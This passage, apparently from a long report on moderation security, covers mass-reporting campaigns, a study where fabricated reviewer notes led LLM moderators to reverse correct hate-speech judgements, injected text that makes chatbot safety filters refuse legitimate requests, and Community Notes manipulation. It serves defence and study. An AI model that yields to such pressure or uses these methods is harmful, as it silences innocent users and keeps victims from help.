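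*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which deals with the related problem of detecting AI-written text, found that cleaning posts just before classification helped, but cleaning the training data removed the disguised examples the model could have learned from.

Normalising text takes little effort, but it discards information. Abusaqer et al. (2026), in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, kept emoticons, punctuation patterns and some capitals because aggressive cleaning can erase cues about which group the hate targets. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025) notes that shortening a stretched-out word can remove signs of emotion or intent. Hosseini and colleagues warned that a spell-checker might increase false alarms by "correcting" a harmless word or a surname into an insult, and speakers of dialects could suffer most.

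A platform could limit this damage by scoring both the original and the cleaned version of a post, then sending it to a human reviewer if the scores differ sharply. This takes reviewers' time and doesn't help when the classifier scores both versions as harmless. Yang and colleagues found that, even with basic normalising, attackers still had ways to alter a post that left it readable to most people.

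### Reading posts as people see them

A text classifier normally receives a post as a string of character codes, while a person sees shapes on a screen. A platform can reduce this difference by converting the post to an image and reading it with a vision model or with optical character recognition, which extracts text from images. *When Vision Fails* (2023) showed that attackers could also defeat these methods, including in tests of toxic-content detection, so reading posts as images works better as a second check than as a replacement for the text classifier.

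Processing an image of every post costs more than reading its text. A platform could save money by checking only posts with unusual characters or layouts, but many of those would be jokes, poems or decorative usernames. If the system also reads text inside uploaded pictures, it will find abuse in screenshots that victims post as evidence. It would then need to identify who sent the original message, or the platform could punish the victim for the attacker's words.

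Yang and colleagues concluded that an effective defence against their attack currently requires changes inside the model. A large platform can make these changes, but a small forum that rents a moderation service has to wait for the supplier to do so.

### Retraining on fresh cases

Abusers adopt new coded terms when platforms start filtering the old ones, as *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes, so a classifier needs recent training examples. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), training on disguised abuse improved detection of disguised Korean text without reducing performance on ordinary text.

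But an attacker can switch to something the new training examples don't cover. Jian and colleagues compared three small language models before and after training on real moderation data. The attacker's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model and rose slightly for the other two. The training data was fixed while the attacker kept adapting, so frequent retraining might still work, but the result suggests that training once on a large batch of old cases won't be enough.

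The new data also has to include harmless posts. Górski and colleagues first set their classifier's thresholds using a Polish test set in which 97% of the items involved crime, and it flagged crime in every safe text. Adding safe examples fixed this, but the classifier then caught less of the disguised material. For a platform, the safe examples should include dialect, reclaimed slurs and victims quoting their abusers, labelled by people who understand them. Experts have to keep doing this work as language changes, and bad actors may try to corrupt the labels.

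Retraining can also change a moderation system's standard without any announcement. Hartmann and colleagues recount that researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of Perspective and found that the number rated toxic had fallen by 49%. A user who appeals after such an update may have her post judged by a different standard from the one used to remove it. Platforms can avoid this confusion by recording which version made each decision.

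### Judging conduct and context

A man who sends his former partner forty messages from six new accounts is harassing her even if every message passes the classifier. A platform can look for signs of harassment that disguising the text doesn't hide, such as repeated contact after a block, many new accounts contacting one person, or a sudden surge of replies from strangers.

Context can also protect harmless speech. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that Perspective's successors take into account who is speaking, who is targeted and what was said before. This would help distinguish a slur between friends from the same slur sent by a stranger, and a victim's quotation of a threat from the original. They want the tool to report when context is missing instead of scoring the text as though context didn't matter.

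A system that uses the speaker's identity to interpret a reclaimed slur can reduce privacy, because it may have to store or guess the speaker's race or sexuality. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the extra data would concern the people least able to bear the risk. Judging conduct requires less sensitive information, but it can still lead to mistakes. A platform might link a harasser's accounts to his sister's because they share a computer, or mistake a wave of supportive messages for an attack.

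Human reviewers can often understand posts that a classifier misjudges, but only if those posts reach them. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of classifier scores, so reviewers can usefully start there. They estimated that for English, reviewing enough of the ranked posts to prevent 80% of users' exposure to hate would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. However, a successfully disguised post gets a low score and ranks low in the review queue. Their simulation also prioritized tweets that attracted early engagement, which could move some disguised posts up the queue, but not a threat that only one woman sees.

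### Limiting repeated tries

Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking anyone whose posts fail the check several times. Jian and colleagues' 2026 results support this idea, because their attacker made most of its gains in the early rounds. For the same reason, a limit of three tries would still need other defences, and a limit of twenty would achieve little. Platforms can also give less feedback, for instance by never showing a score. However, Jigsaw offered code for warning people about their wording as they type, and these warnings can help abusive users find wording that passes the check as well as persuade others to calm down.

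An attacker can get around these limits by opening more accounts or practising on a downloaded moderation model. Jian and colleagues found that some of the rewrites also worked on systems the attacker hadn't practised against.

Limits on blocked posts can also magnify a classifier's bias. Suppose a platform suspends anyone with three blocked posts in a month, and two people each write 50 harmless posts. The classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the first person's posts and 5% of the second's, because she writes in a dialect it handles badly. If the errors are independent, the first person has about a 1.4% chance of suspension and the second about 46%, so a fivefold difference in error rates produces a roughly 33-fold difference in the chance of suspension. The platform could reduce the harm by briefly delaying the person's next post instead of suspending them, or by having someone check the blocked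 posts before it imposes a penalty. People who were wrongly blocked also need enough explanation to appeal, which limits how much the platform can keep secret.

### Letting targets filter their own feeds

Jigsaw also lists an experimental browser extension that lets readers choose how much toxicity they see in comments. Someone facing a wave of abuse could set such a filter very strictly without removing posts for other readers.

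Filtering is also more accurate where abuse is concentrated. In the earlier error-rate example, four in five of the classifier's flags were wrong across a whole platform. If the same classifier filtered an inbox where half the messages were abusive, about 98% of its flags would be correct. It would still miss disguised posts, and it might hide messages from friends who use dialect or reclaimed slurs, but the target could adjust the setting or exempt people she knows.

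A filter that hides abusive messages only from the woman they target leaves them visible to her employer, her family and anyone the attacker hopes to recruit. It can also hide a threat she needs to know about, such as a message saying that the attacker is outside her house. A safer design would keep the hidden messages as evidence and let a friend she trusts read them for her.

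## How can moderation be turned against innocent people?

A man who wants to silence his former partner online can get her harmless posts removed, without posting anything abusive himself, if he persuades the platform that they break its rules. He needs the platform to make a false positive error, so his task may become easier if the platform gets stricter to reduce false negatives, such as disguised threats that it fails to catch.

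### How mass reporting works

Meta's rule against mass reporting covers people who work together to report an account or post "to get it incorrectly taken down", according to Gleicher (2021), in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report*. Take a nurse who posts about measles vaccination and has angered an anti-vaccine group. An attack on her might go through five steps:

1. An organiser picks one of her posts that a hurried stranger could misread, such as one that quotes a false claim in order to correct it.
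2. Members of the group each file a complaint from their own accounts, so the platform appears to be hearing from many separate people.
3. The platform's software processes the complaints. If it treats their number as evidence, it may remove the post automatically or move it to the front of a reviewer's queue.
4. The removal goes on the nurse's record as a violation. After several violations, the platform may restrict or disable her account.
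5. She appeals. Her followers can't see her posts until someone reverses the decision, and the group can report her again once she returns.

If the nurse is offline during the week of a measles outbreak, the group has achieved most of what it wanted, even if it loses the appeal.

A copyright or trademark complaint may need fewer people, because one person claiming to be the owner can file it. PiunikaWeb (2026) explains that Meta accepts trademark reports only from rights holders or their representatives, and that it can permanently disable accounts that repeatedly infringe. An attacker who falsely claims to own someone's photographs could therefore do more damage with three complaints than a crowd could with a hundred.

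People can also use false reports to threaten others. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015), a study of reports sent to a women's media organisation, describes "false flaggers" who reported accounts for harassment that had not happened. Some wanted to draw reviewers' attention to their own side of a dispute, often to intimidate or warn.

### Documented campaigns

In 2021, Meta removed a network in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. Its members sent hundreds of complaints against some targets and thousands against others. They mostly used authentic and duplicate accounts, so a search for fake accounts alone would have missed many of them. Gleicher didn't report how many targets lost their accounts.

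A more recent case comes from Albania, where protests against a luxury coastal development began in May 2026. Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution* reports dozens of cases in which platforms removed content or restricted or disabled accounts connected to the protests. Most appeared to involve coordinated copyright complaints. Some accounts received several notices within minutes, and attackers also targeted new profiles that activists created after being suspended. Those affected included journalists and the leader of an opposition party, and users said they had received copyright strikes for their own material, according to Babel.

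Repro Uncensored, which campaigns against online censorship, says that one person who filed complaints admitted receiving $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down several accounts. Nobody has established who paid. Activists have accused the government, but CEETV reports that there is no publicly verified evidence of its involvement. According to SafeJournalists' *Meta must urgently clarify recent restrictions affecting media and public-interest accounts*, Meta acknowledged on 4 September that it had removed some of the accounts incorrectly and said it had restored some. The acknowledgement does not establish what caused the errors.

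The cause matters because platforms also make such mistakes when no attacker is involved. On 17 October, Meta shut the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for several hours during a nationwide day of action. Meta blamed its automated systems, according to Free Press' *Tell Meta*, and no known reporting campaign led to the shutdown. The organisers had the same experience as victims of mass reporting, and only Meta's records could show that the cause was different.

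Other groups have asked Meta to use those records. SHARE Foundation's *Instagram Sabotage* (2026) describes renewed attacks on accounts run by campaigners, independent news outlets and civil society groups, and calls on Meta to investigate possible coordinated networks.

Two campaigns against health communicators used related methods. The Italian and French network that Meta removed in 2021 was linked to an anti-vaccination movement, and it flooded medical professionals and others with hostile comments, which Meta calls brigading. In January 2020, activists attacked a paediatrician in Cincinnati over a TikTok video supporting vaccines. They posted one-star reviews on doctor-rating sites with false stories about her practice, according to The Hospitalist. Sixteen volunteers worked around the clock for a week to help her ban and block more than 6,000 users. False reviews exploit a rating system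 much as false reports exploit a moderation system, but neither case shows a platform removing a health worker's posts because of false reports.

Meta's *Security* includes mass-reporting networks among the more than 200 networks whose removal the company has announced since 2017, but doesn't give a separate total for them. Mass reporting isn't among the five kinds of threat covered in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). The report does describe about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, that someone was probably storing for later use. Meta lists them under fraud, but aged accounts could also help make false complaints look independent.

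### How much should a report count?

A platform that ignored reports would fail to protect people when the classifier misses abuse aimed at them, so it has to decide how much weight to give each report. Suppose a post has a 5% chance of breaking the rules before anyone reports it, or odds of 1 to 19. If a post that breaks the rules is five times as likely to be reported as a harmless one, each independent report multiplies the odds by five.

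| Reports | Odds that the post breaks the rules | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One | 5 to 19 | 21% |
| Two independent | 25 to 19 | 57% |
| Three independent | 125 to 19 | 87% |
| Four independent | 625 to 19 | 97% |
| Three from one coordinated group, counted as one | 5 to 19 | 21% |

A platform that automatically removes posts with an 85% chance of breaking the rules would take down the post after three independent reports. If it failed to notice that three friends had planned their reports together, it would take down an innocent person's post on evidence that supports only a 21% chance. The chance is still 5% if the friends would have reported her whatever she wrote, because their reports then contain no information about the post.

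#### Reporter reputation

The multiplier of five is an average, and a platform can improve on it by tracking how reliable each person's reports are. Someone who reports half of the rule-breaking posts she sees and 10% of the harmless ones has a multiplier of five. If she reports only 2% of the harmless ones, her multiplier is 25. A man who reports half of his former partner's posts, whether or not they break the rules, has a multiplier of one, so the platform can ignore his reports about her.

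The platform can't see which posts people noticed and chose not to report, so it might judge people's reports by the share of their earlier ones that proved correct. This works only if someone checks the reports, because if false reports lead to automatic removals that the system records as correct, each one improves the false reporter's reputation. Only reports that a person has reviewed, or that have been upheld on appeal, should count towards reputation.

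An attacker can also build a good record by reporting obvious spam for a few months before falsely reporting his target. Keeping separate reputations for different kinds of report would limit this, since someone who identifies spam accurately may still judge harassment poorly. The system should give new reporters' reports reasonable weight, because a woman who has just received her first threat has no record.

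#### Detecting coordination

A platform can look for related reports by checking for accounts that repeatedly report the same people or that act in sudden bursts. It also has to decide what kind of coordination it objects to. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) notes that Meta's 2019 definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour centred on fake accounts, while its 2021 category of coordinated social harm covers networks of mostly authentic users. The Vietnamese case shows why platforms need the wider category.

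Honest reports can look coordinated too. If a woman asks ten friends to report a man who has published her address, their complaints will arrive together and name the same person. The platform could count them as one report when deciding whether to remove the post automatically, but still send the post to a reviewer promptly. The reviewer can see the address in the post, so the number of reports hardly matters.

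Punishing people for mistaken reports would discourage some victims from reporting. A participant in *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) described thinking twice about reporting an account for fear of getting banned. A platform can give less weight to a person's reports without suspending that person's account, which protects targets of false reports while harming frightened or confused reporters less.

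### Arguing with an AI moderator

Some platforms combine a language model with human review. The model judges a post, a reviewer agrees or objects, and the model decides again. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, tested what happens when the objection is fabricated. The attack can go in either direction:

- Whitewashing presents hateful content as harmless, for example as a joke, so that the model withdraws a correct judgement and the post stays up.
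- Smearing presents harmless content as hateful, for example by claiming that it contains coded prejudice, so that the model condemns an innocent post.

The team used posts from two public datasets, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which contains social media posts involving stereotypes, and the Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC), which focuses on hate that depends on context. Each model first labelled a post as hateful or normal. The team then showed the model its label and a note, supposedly from a trained human reviewer, that supported the wrong label. The model then labelled the post again.

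Some notes simply disagreed, while others gave a false explanation of the post, proposed a slanted rule for what counts as hate, or did both. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after the kind of note that lowered its accuracy most, which was the rule and explanation together for GPT-5.1 and the rule alone for Gemini 2.5.

| Model and dataset | All posts | Hateful posts | Harmless posts |
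|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, SBIC | 84% → 63% | 78% → 56% | 90% → 71% |
| GPT-5.1, IHC | 76% → 53% | 76% → 61% | 77% → 45% |
| Gemini 2.5, SBIC | 85% → 44% | 89% → 54% | 80% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5, IHC | 76% → 32% | 86% → 51% | 67% → 14% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini were almost equally accurate before the attack, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown that Gemini was much more likely to change correct answers when challenged. Disagreement alone reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy on SBIC by only three percentage points, but reduced Gemini's by 20. Claude 4.5 started slightly ahead of both, at 86%, and fell to 38%.

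Smearing harmless posts worked better against most models than disguising hateful ones. When the note contained both a rule and an explanation, the four models in the main comparison lost an average of 70% of their accuracy on harmless IHC posts, but 23% on hateful ones. The imbalance was particularly large for Gemma4-E4B, a small Google model, whose accuracy on SBIC fell from 91% to 30% on harmless posts but only from 65% to 60% on hateful ones. GPT-5.1 was less consistent, and on SBIC the strongest attack reduced its accuracy slightly more on hateful posts than on harmless ones.

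Llama 3.1-8B had the opposite weakness. After bare disagreement, its accuracy on SBIC fell from 75% to 13% for hateful posts and from 71% to 36% for harmless ones. A platform using Llama would therefore be more likely to leave a threat online than to remove an innocent person's post, which is the more likely error with Gemma. Larger models weren't safer either. Among three Qwen models from the same family, the largest was the most accurate before the attack and the least accurate after it.

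Some of the changed answers that count as errors may be reasonable, because the labels in such datasets are debatable. For example, IHC labels one short message wishing that things go well at Berkeley as hateful, which nobody could work out from the text alone. But debatable labels can't explain why Gemini classified only 14% of harmless IHC posts correctly after the attack, when it had classified 67% correctly without help.

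#### Can the model learn to stand firm?

Lu and colleagues tested defensive instructions on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma, under the attack that combined a rule with an explanation. In one test, they told the models to set the reviewer's opinion aside and judge only the text. On SBIC, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 22% to 44%, still far below the 76% it had scored before the attack. Gemma's accuracy rose only from 47% to 50%. Asking the models to check their answers again helped Qwen less and Gemma about as little.

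In another test, the researchers added a second reviewer's note that supported the model's original, correct answer. Overall accuracy rose, but mainly because the models began to call nearly everything hateful. With this note, Qwen correctly classified 99.8% of hateful SBIC posts but only 8% of harmless ones. A platform that looked only at overall accuracy could have adopted this defence even though it did almost nothing for people whose harmless posts were smeared as hateful.

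Additional training worked much better. The attack had cut the accuracy of three small models by 53–97%, but after training on examples of such disputes, it cut accuracy by only 1–3%. The examples resembled the attack used in the test, so a new style of argument might be more effective. The trained models may also have become less willing to accept honest corrections. That would be a serious drawback, because a truthful note in the same format had raised Qwen's accuracy on SBIC from 76% to 97% before the additional training.

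A platform could keep the model's first judgement, show the post to a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first reviewer's objection, and change the decision only if both reviewers disagree with the model. The same model then wouldn't have to both accept corrections from a reviewer and withstand pressure from him.

#### Who could pose as a reviewer?

In the experiment, the attacker's words always arrived with the authority of a trained reviewer. An ordinary user who clicks the report button doesn't have that authority, so the results don't show what a mob could do to a large platform. Several other people might come closer:

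| Attacker | How he might reach the model | What limits the threat |
|---|---|---|
| A dishonest or bribed reviewer | Ordinary access at work | He may be able to remove the post himself, so fooling the model adds little |
| An outsider with a reviewer's stolen login | The same review tool | Login security and records of who made each decision |
| A volunteer moderator on a small forum | The forum's own tools | Other moderators, if there are any |
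| A user who files a report or an appeal | A text box, if the platform passes its contents to the model | The model should know that the text came from a user |

The model increases a dishonest reviewer's power most when the platform treats his opinion as advice and lets the model decide. He could then get an innocent post removed while the records show that the software made the decision.

The user's text box is a more worrying route because anyone can use it. The risk depends on whether the model gives a complaint less weight than a reviewer's note. Lu and colleagues didn't test this, but Ye and colleagues found that models often infer who is speaking from the style of a text, even when the text is labeled as coming from someone else. A complaint written like a reviewer's note might therefore get some of the weight of a real one. Platforms can avoid the problem by using complaint text only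 to find the relevant rule or missing context, which a person then confirms.

The tests covered only English text and models that newer ones have since replaced. They show that a model that is good at the task can still be easy to persuade. They do not measure how often anyone has exploited this on a live platform.

### Making a safety filter block its own user

Attackers can also make a chatbot's safety filter reject legitimate requests. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes how they can cause these false positives by inserting text into a user's requests to trigger the filter, or by corrupting the examples used to train it. Under NIST's taxonomy, this would be an availability breakdown.

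Suppose a woman uses a chatbot to find out about shelters and protection orders, and her partner has access to her computer. If he alters the software that sends her questions so that it adds certain text to them, the chatbot could refuse every one. The added text doesn't have to be harmful, and the refusals would look like an ordinary fault. She might conclude that the chatbot doesn't discuss domestic violence and give up.

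As with malicious browser extensions, an attacker with this much access could also read her messages or lock her out. According to the 2024 paper, inspecting the local software and its configuration files can remove the trigger, but few patients or abuse victims would know where to look. Corrupting the training examples could affect many more users, but it requires a place in the filter's supply chain.

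A filter that checks retrieved documents might be easier to abuse. In the medical tests by Sakib and colleagues, the system gave no answer when a detector flagged a record. Someone could exploit a similar rule by adding suspicious-looking text to a sound page, perhaps in a comment, so that the filter blocks good medical advice. A safer system would discard the suspicious passage and answer from the remaining sources. Operators can also watch for sudden jumps in how often a user's requests are refused, and tell users which part of a request caused a refusal.

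### Manipulating Community Notes

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers can propose a note under a misleading post, and other volunteers rate whether it is helpful. Meta uses a similar system. Without removing any posts, a manipulator could attach a misleading note to a doctor's accurate post, or suppress a note that corrects a false rumour about a private person.

Simple majority voting would let a large group win every time. Community Notes instead looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Its core algorithm models the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

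*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ,

where *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the user is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ stand for the viewpoints of the user and the note, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. If only like-minded people praise a note, the last term explains most of their praise and *i*ₙ stays low. If people on both sides praise it, viewpoint can't explain the agreement, and *i*ₙ rises. Notes generally need a score above 0.40 to appear.

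Like the grouping of reports in the earlier example, this method counts independent voices, and an attacker can try to fake the independence. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) used X's published code and data to simulate a group of accounts that first build rating histories that make them look like political opponents, then all support the same note. They did not run the attack on the live platform.

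Up to 10.7% of notes that scored below the median could be pushed over the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings each. The figure was 7.0% when the accounts could imitate only the narrower range of viewpoints that the team had achieved in its own simulation. No note classed as "not helpful" could be pushed over the threshold with so few ratings. The team estimated that manipulating one note would cost about $30, at $3 a month for each phone-verified account.

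A flaw in the mathematics also means that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. With the users' positions held fixed, the algorithm fits a line through the ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis, and the note's score depends on the line's height at zero. If everyone who has rated a note sits at −0.5 and gives it 1, the line is flat, with a height of 1. If someone at −1 then rates the note 0, or "not helpful", the line climbs steeply between the two points and reaches a height of 2 at zero, which raises the score. The real algorithm penalises steep lines, which shrinks the effect but doesn't always remove it.

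#### Suppressing good notes

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, examined the opposite attack, also in simulation. They found that 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. Even without coordination, when about 12% of raters consistently marked down any note they thought helpful, only unhelpful notes were published. A filter normally removes unreliable raters by comparing their ratings with the consensus, but the bad raters had already shifted that consensus.

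Reaching 12% would be difficult on a large platform. TikTok reported more than 80,000 contributors to its version in July 2025, so an attacker would need roughly 9,600 accounts. The estimate of fewer than ten ratings suggests that attacking a single note is much more practical. Helpful notes also often fail without an attack. In most of Truong and colleagues' simulations with honest raters, the algorithm suppressed over 40% of them.

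#### X's defences

Both studies concentrate on the core algorithm, but X has other safeguards. It looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, which makes it risky to reuse a group of fake opponents. Selvam and colleagues also introduced a check based on ratings that X requested from contributors. If a note's score among these ratings differs too much from its overall score, the note doesn't appear.

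Attackers can't easily choose which of their accounts X will ask about a note. If X asked only 1% of users about each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost from about $30 to $3,000. This is an illustration, not a measure of X's actual protection. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X's parent company, but anyone can examine the code they published.

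Higher thresholds would also make an attack harder, but they would delay notes further. Truong and colleagues cite a finding that only 8.3% of submitted notes were published, after an average of 26 hours. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that X has tightened its thresholds and, since late 2025, has used a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. The second model may get corrections to readers sooner, but it could leave fewer honest ratings for an attacker to outweigh.

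### False reports and appeals under EU law

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to warn people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" reports or complaints, and then to stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period, according to Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse*. Platforms must assess each case individually. The penalty restricts the person's ability to file complaints, so a confused reporter needn't lose her account.

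The rule works better against one person who files 200 absurd complaints than against a coordinated group. If 200 people each file one false complaint, none of them has filed frequently. A claim to own someone else's photograph may also not count as manifestly unfounded until the platform has checked who took it. Platforms therefore need to look at the campaign as a whole, even where the legal penalty applies to individuals.

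Article 23 also requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. That is reasonable for persistent abusers, but a platform that wrongly upholds several false reports against someone could suspend the victim as a repeat offender. Before counting past violations against a user, platforms should check whether the same group of accounts reported most of them.

*All DSA Articles* summarises victims' two main routes of appeal. Article 20 requires platforms to provide an internal complaints system. If that fails, Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent certified body. Most of these duties don't apply to micro and small companies. Albania isn't an EU member, so the activists there can't rely on them in the same way.

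An appeal can help only if someone looks at the evidence again, and that may not happen if AI also handles the appeal or the platform withholds the disputed content. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, raised concerns about due process even though the user had made severe threats against a journalist. The Oversight Board (2026) called for appeals that let users explain their side in writing and for human review to be prioritized in difficult cases.

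When an attacker wants to silence someone only briefly, a fast appeal matters as much as a fair one. Instagram told the target of the trademark complaint described by PiunikaWeb that appeals typically take just over a day, longer than many protests last. After the Albanian removals, the European Federation of Journalists and its partners asked for a rapid channel with human review for journalists and media organisations facing coordinated attacks. That channel would help newspapers, but nurses and private citizens would still wait in the ordinary queue.

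Platforms should decide whether to leave a disputed post up during review based on which mistake is easier to undo. A disputed copyright claim over a protest video can usually wait for a person to check it. A post that reveals where someone lives should come down first, with a quick review in case the report was false. Leaving every post up until an appeal is decided would protect people from false reports, but it would also let a stalker keep his victim's address online by appealing.

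## Which safeguards protect the whole service, and who must provide them?

Operators can't know which attack will come next, so they also need safeguards that reduce the harm from several kinds of attack. These include combining filters and keeping records that let a doctor or regulator work out what went wrong.

### How much does another layer add?

In layered defence, also called defence in depth, an attack must get past several safeguards in turn. A health chatbot might screen the user's question, use a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, and check the answer before showing it. If each of these three layers misses 10% of attacks, and they fail independently, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% of attacks.

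Layers fail independently when getting past one doesn't make an attack any more likely to get past the next. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that developers usually assume this because the safeguards look different, without testing it. But a false claim written like a clinical guideline might get past all three layers for the same reason. In the table's hypothetical cases, a certain share of attacks gets past every layer and the layers miss the rest independently, but each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall.

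| Attacks that fool every layer | Missed by one layer | Missed by two | Missed by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If 5% of attacks fool every layer, the third layer adds almost nothing.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how real safeguards combine, using 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. The safeguards should have blocked 560 of these actions. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two of the models each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but both missed 5.2%. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the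 rules and one of these models, about what independence predicts.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers, ln *P* / ln *g*, where *P* is the share of attacks that every layer misses and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two models were equivalent to ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules with one model were equivalent to about 2.1.

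A layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it will add to a combined system. Extra rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20%, but they stopped nothing new when Yang combined them with three models, because at least one model was already catching each action they caught.

Nobody in Yang's tests was trying to beat the safeguards. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a field they weren't written for, and an attacker who knew the rules could probably get even more past them. The tests used software commands, so the percentages don't show how well filters would catch bad medical advice. Still, the results suggest that an operator should combine different kinds of safeguard, such as a language model and a fixed limit on doses.

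Buying models from different companies may not be enough to protect the service. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. According to research described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), errors become more correlated as models become more capable. Some of this overlap arises because certain cases are hard for any model. Yang estimated that difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on the method.

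### Limiting what the system can do

Some safeguards work even when an attack goes undetected. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, recommends planning for an agent's model to behave as maliciously as possible, so that the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A health assistant might be able to draft a message to a clinic but not send it, or read a medication list but not change it. Utah's fixed list of drugs that can be renewed works on the same principle. A social platform could let software hide a post for a few hours but require a person to approve permanently deleting an account.

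These limits don't stop an assistant from giving bad advice. They also protect people less if the system asks for approval too often, because a patient who confirms twenty harmless actions a day may not read the next request.

### Choosing the sources

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, recommend that chatbots and search engines answer health questions only from sources vetted by professional medical societies. They object that these systems now treat a question about chest pain the same way as one about restaurant hours. A vetted list would exclude the supplement seller's page, most of the stem cell clinics and the bixonimania preprints. It might still include the *Cureus* article that cited those preprints, if the societies accepted every peer-reviewed journal.

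Google's ordinary search ranks academic and government sites above commercial ones for health questions, but *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) says it is unclear whether Google's AI Overviews follow the same standard. Ranking is more flexible than a closed list of approved sources, which may have nothing on a rare disease or last week's outbreak. An assistant could use vetted sources first and clearly label any others it needs. Neither ranking nor a closed list protects users from a dishonest operator, because the operator chooses the sources.

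### Checking who the operator is

Companies that sell access to a model could verify the identity of anyone who builds a health chatbot with it, and ask for proof of professional registration if the product claims to offer medical care. This would make it harder for a banned operator to return under another name, and would give injured patients someone to sue. It wouldn't show whether a registered clinic is honest, and an operator who downloads a model can avoid the check.

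Rescorla notes that most internet platforms make no real attempt to verify who their users are. Extending identity checks to all users would do more harm than checking only operators, because some users have good reason to stay anonymous, such as a woman asking how to leave a violent husband. A company that gives medical advice to thousands of people has no such reason.

### What can human reviewers catch?

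Companies often plan for human review as the last layer of protection. *CivicShield* (2026) estimates how a government chatbot would withstand an attack spread over several messages. Three automated layers miss 30%, 15% and 20% of attacks, and human reviewers miss 5%. Multiplying these rates gives an overall miss rate of 0.045%. But the 5% refers to cases that software has already flagged. An attack that passes all three automated layers may raise no flag, so a reviewer may never see it. Without human review, the overall miss rate is 0.9%, twenty times higher.

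Reviewers also have limited time. The classifier in the earlier error-rate example flags 24,650 posts in every million, and four in five of those are harmless. Checking them all at one minute each would take about 411 hours. A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms can easily start approving posts without reading them properly. Health messages can be even harder to check. DeVerna and colleagues point out that a public health agency used to vet a small set of advisories, but can't vet millions of personalised versions.

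Referring a dangerous action to a human reviewer is therefore not the same as catching an attack. One of Yang's models referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and five of the study's conclusions depended on whether such referrals counted as catches or misses.

Reviewers are probably most useful for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting an account or changing a prescription. They should also check a random sample of cases the software passed, because reviewing only flagged cases can't show what the filters miss. Reviewers are more likely to catch the software's mistakes if they form an opinion before seeing its decision.

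### Harm without a record

A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet asked ChatGPT for advice, then replaced table salt with sodium bromide. He was later hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors did not learn that he had used ChatGPT until days into his treatment, and they could not retrieve the conversation to see what it had told him.

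DeVerna and colleagues use this case to argue that the institutions meant to prevent harm from AI health information mostly cannot see it. A doctor's advice goes in the patient's chart, and a dangerous drug leads to reports of side effects, but a chatbot's advice leaves no record outside the company that runs it. Patients may not complain either, because a confident answer gives no sign of a mistake. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a symptom, they may never connect that conversation to a late diagnosis.

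The bromide case apparently involved no attacker, but missing records would also hide an attack. If a man stopped taking metformin because of advice on a planted web page, his doctor would see only his high blood sugar.

The claim that no record exists is a little too strong. Many chatbots let users reread old conversations, and journalists, courts and the OECD's incident register have documented some cases of harm. But the documented cases include only harm that somebody noticed and linked to a chatbot, so they can't show how common such harm is.

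DeVerna and colleagues recommend changes in three areas:

- For transparency, patients should have a right to their own health conversations with an AI system, so that they can show them to a doctor. Companies should report harmful exchanges to a shared system, including those they flag internally, and give independent researchers continuing access to the products people actually use.
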